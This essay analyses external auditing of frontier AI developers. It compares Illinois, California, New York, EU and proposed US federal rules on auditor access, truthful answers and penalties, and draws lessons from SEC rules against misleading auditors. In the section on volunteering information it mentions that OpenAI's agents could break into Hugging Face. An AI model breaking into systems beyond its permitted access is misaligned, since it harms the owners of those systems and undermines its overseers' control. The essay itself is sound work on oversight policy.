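Each of these duties is harder to enforce than the one before. Anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor, and if the company refuses access, the unanswered written request is evidence of that. A court can check whether an answer was false by comparing it with the logs. But to show that someone failed to volunteer a fact, it needs evidence that the person knew the fact and realised it mattered. The law is therefore least effective at making people volunteer facts, which is also the main reason for scheduled contact.

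### State laws

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the law requires annual independent audits, unlike California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Those two laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Supporters of audits had tried to include them in both laws but failed, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

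The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to be audited starting in January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's main section, including the requirement to follow its own published framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year, so an auditor may still worry about being hired again.

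The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work. The access clause doesn't mention staff, and it would be hard to argue that "materials" includes them. The developer may also forbid the auditor to take notes or copies, which would make it hard to compare this year's answers with last year's.

The result of an Illinois audit also depends on how precisely the developer has written its framework. A developer with no one on the night shift violates a framework that promises someone reads the alerts at all hours, but it might pass if the framework promises only to "monitor internal use".

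California passed two more laws in September 2026, but they mainly regulate auditors. From 2029, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) bars anyone who isn't on a state register from auditing compliance with state AI rules. A registered auditor's report must describe any material gaps in its access, but the report goes to the developer and the law doesn't require publication. The law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with a developer only while they are taking part in an audit of it. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

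The second law requires a state agency to act by 2028 on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", according to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary. An early draft gave developers a reason to take part. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. The summary of the final version does not mention this presumption.

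### The European Union and the proposed federal law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, but not to hire an outside evaluator. Signatories to the Act's Code of Practice agree to use independent evaluators and give them "appropriate" access, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

The European Commission has stronger powers than those evaluators. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer for refusing, or for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A developer can therefore break the rule by leaving information out, even if everything it states is true. The rule covers the Commission's requests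 but not questions from an auditor the developer has hired.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would impose broader duties than any of these laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced and referred to House committees on 23 July, with no later action by early September. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals.

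The bill would require a yearly compliance audit and give the auditor timely access to "materials, records, personnel, systems". Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need continuing assessment by an organisation that the Department of Commerce has licensed. This assessor would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, so a vague framework would protect the developer less than in Illinois.

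| Law | Must the developer hire an auditor? | Access | Truthful answers | Frequency | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yes | Materials; staff not mentioned | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yearly | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 (in force) and New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | None for auditors | Similar bans | No audits | $1 million per violation; in New York, $3 million for later ones |
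| California AB 1405 and SB 813 (enacted September 2026) | No | None, but auditors must report gaps | Duties fall on auditors | Not set | Removal of the auditor from the register |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Only under the Code, with exceptions | "Appropriate" for evaluators; wide for the Commission | Owed to the Commission | Mainly when a model is new or changes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
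| US FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Records, staff and systems | Only in certain reports | Yearly audit; for the largest developers, assessments at least every six months | $1 million per violation per day |

No law in the table requires regular meetings between auditors and staff. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because an assessor with a continuing duty and a right to see personnel could set up monthly interviews without relying on the developer's goodwill. A yearly audit in Illinois could consist of one visit and a review of many documents.

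The bill would also give the assessor less reason to overlook a problem, such as an empty rota, to keep a good relationship with the developer. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. The assessor would have to describe any material limit on its access. It could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

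The FRONTIER Act would let auditors question a developer's staff, but it might also remove a protection that auditors would have in Illinois. The Illinois ban on misleading statements doesn't specify an audience, so it probably covers what a developer tells its auditor. The FRONTIER Act would punish false statements in a developer's public reports on its models and in its formal responses to assessments, but it has no express rule against misleading the auditor. It would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning audits and the disclosure of catastrophic risks. Courts would have to decide whether that wording displaces the Illinois ban.

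### Volunteering information

None of these texts places a general duty on developers to volunteer information to an auditor. They do require developers to report some incidents to a government unprompted, but often only after serious harm. Goyal and colleagues point out that OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without triggering mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, whose definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk.

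Illinois uses much the same definition. It counts a loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. Neither definition would cover an unstaffed night shift, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

### How much a fine can do

A legal penalty adds to *C*, the cost of being caught hiding something. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer earns $10 billion a year, and that admitting to the missing night cover would delay a release by three weeks and cost it $30 million. Illinois could fine it at most $1 million for a first violation, so the fine alone wouldn't make honesty worthwhile even if the auditor were certain to find out.

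The FRONTIER Act's penalty grows each day. If the developer withheld the rota for 90 days after the auditor asked for it, the fine could reach $90 million, and the developer would be better off financially handing it over if the chance of getting caught were above one in three. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million, which lowers the threshold to one in ten. Courts and regulators often impose less than the maximum, but a developer caught deceiving an auditor would also lose customers and goodwill. In Illinois, where the developer has to publish a redacted copy of the report, the embarrassment would probably deter it more than the fine.

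Fines are much less effective at getting a developer to disclose knowledge that leaves no trace. At a 2% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $1.5 billion to outweigh a $30 million loss, and no fine in the table comes near that for this developer. A legal duty can therefore replace trust for rotas, logs and test results, which an auditor can demand and check, but it can only support trust for hunches and worries. It could do so, for instance, by guaranteeing that the auditor will return next month whatever it wrote last time.

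### The American rule against misleading an auditor

Financial law has dealt with the same problem for decades. Rule 13b2-2 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids directors and officers of listed companies from making materially false or misleading statements to the company's auditor, or from leaving out a material fact if the omission makes their statements misleading.

After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the SEC extended the rule. The rule now also forbids officers, directors and people acting under their direction from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing an auditor when they know, or should know, that this could make the accounts materially misleading. The SEC's examples include threatening to cancel an audit firm's other contracts if it objects to the accounts, and trying to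 have a partner removed from the audit for objecting.

In the example of the manufacturer with $300 million of unsold stock, the vice-president has seen a rival's better product. If the finance director knows about the product and tells the auditor that demand looks strong, she has probably broken the rule. It is much less clear that she has broken it if she only hands over the stock records and the auditor asks nothing about demand.

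American auditing standards require an auditor to get a letter of written representations from management before signing its opinion. The letter confirms, among other things, that the company has made all its financial records available and disclosed any fraud it knows of. If managers refuse to sign, the auditor can't give a clean opinion and will usually withdraw or decline to give one. A manager who signs while hiding something the letter covers has made a false statement, so the rule against lying to auditors also applies to what she withheld.

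Sarbanes-Oxley also creates a duty to volunteer information. Every quarter, the chief executive and finance director must certify that they have told the auditor about all significant deficiencies in the company's financial controls. British company law goes a little further. Each director must confirm that, as far as he knows, the auditor is aware of all relevant information, and that he has taken the steps he should have taken to find out. The second part matters if the vice-president never mentioned the trade show to anyone, because a finance director who didn't know about it could honestly sign a statement that covered only what he knew.

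These rules work only if someone enforces them. The ban on misleading auditors dates from 1979, more than two decades before the telephone company WorldCom collapsed with over $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries. A special committee of WorldCom's board reported in 2003 that staff had altered documents to hide problems from the auditor, Arthur Andersen, and had refused it access to the computerised general ledger. Andersen sometimes knew it wasn't getting full cooperation but didn't tell the board's audit committee. An AI auditor with a legal right to see staff could make the same mistake if it accepted every month for a year that an employee was too busy to meet.

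### A similar rule for AI developers

A version of this rule for AI developers could forbid executives to mislead the external auditor about catastrophic risks or the measures against them. The main difference from the Illinois ban is that it would punish individuals, whereas Illinois fines the company. The person deciding whether to mention the empty night shift may be an executive whose bonus depends on the release. The SEC can seek fines from individuals and ask a court to bar them from running a listed company, which is a much larger *C* for that executive than a share of a $1 million corporate fine.

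METR says it made some choices about what to publish in order to protect its relationships with developers. The ban on coercion would reduce this pressure, because a developer could not lawfully threaten to end an auditor's access over an unfavourable finding. But the developer could still quietly hire a different auditor the next year and give another reason, so the law would also need to fix the length of the auditor's appointment.

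The chief executive and the head of safety could regularly sign a letter confirming that they had told the auditor about every significant deficiency in the company's safety controls. METR has already asked Anthropic for a similar assurance. A legal penalty for a false statement would make such an assurance more believable, though the auditor would still have to check it.

It is hard to decide which deficiencies count as significant. Accountants have a definition and years of argument about how to apply it, but AI auditors have neither, and punishing an executive for guessing wrong would be unfair. The auditor and developer could start with a short list of significant deficiencies, such as any period when nobody reads the alerts, and add to it each quarter.

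### Lawyers and narrow answers

Legal risk can also make people say less. If a false statement is an offence and silence isn't, a company's lawyers will advise it to say as little as possible. Suppose an engineer can answer 30 of an auditor's questions, with a 4% chance of an honest mistake in each. If she answers all of them, the chance of at least one false statement is 1 − 0.96³⁰, or about 71%. If a lawyer limits her to the five questions that the company can't avoid, the chance falls to about 18%, but the auditor loses 25 answers, nearly all of which would have been correct.

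She may also answer differently. A lawyer will want the questions in advance and the answers in writing. E-mailed requests got more one-sided replies in Saiewitz's experiment, so a rule meant to make meetings more honest could lead to more one-sided answers by replacing meetings with correspondence. Lawyers may also start to lead the company's internal safety reviews to make them legally privileged. Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes privileged information, and an auditor with similar terms would then see less than before the rule.

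This is a serious objection to punishing every wrong answer, but lawmakers can avoid most of the problem. Illinois exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, which should cover the engineer's honest mistakes. The part of the SEC's rule that covers false statements applies to directors and officers, so an AI version could likewise leave an engineer free to speculate unless an executive had told her to mislead the auditor. Lawyers could then work on the signed letter, where precise wording is useful, and stay out of the monthly interviews.

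The law should also protect developers that correct their answers, as Anthropic did with its answer to METR about the chain of thought. A lawyer worried about liability for the first answer might have advised against rechecking it. If the law exempted developers from penalties for any honest error they corrected within, say, 30 days of discovering it, the lawyer would have a reason to recommend rechecking.
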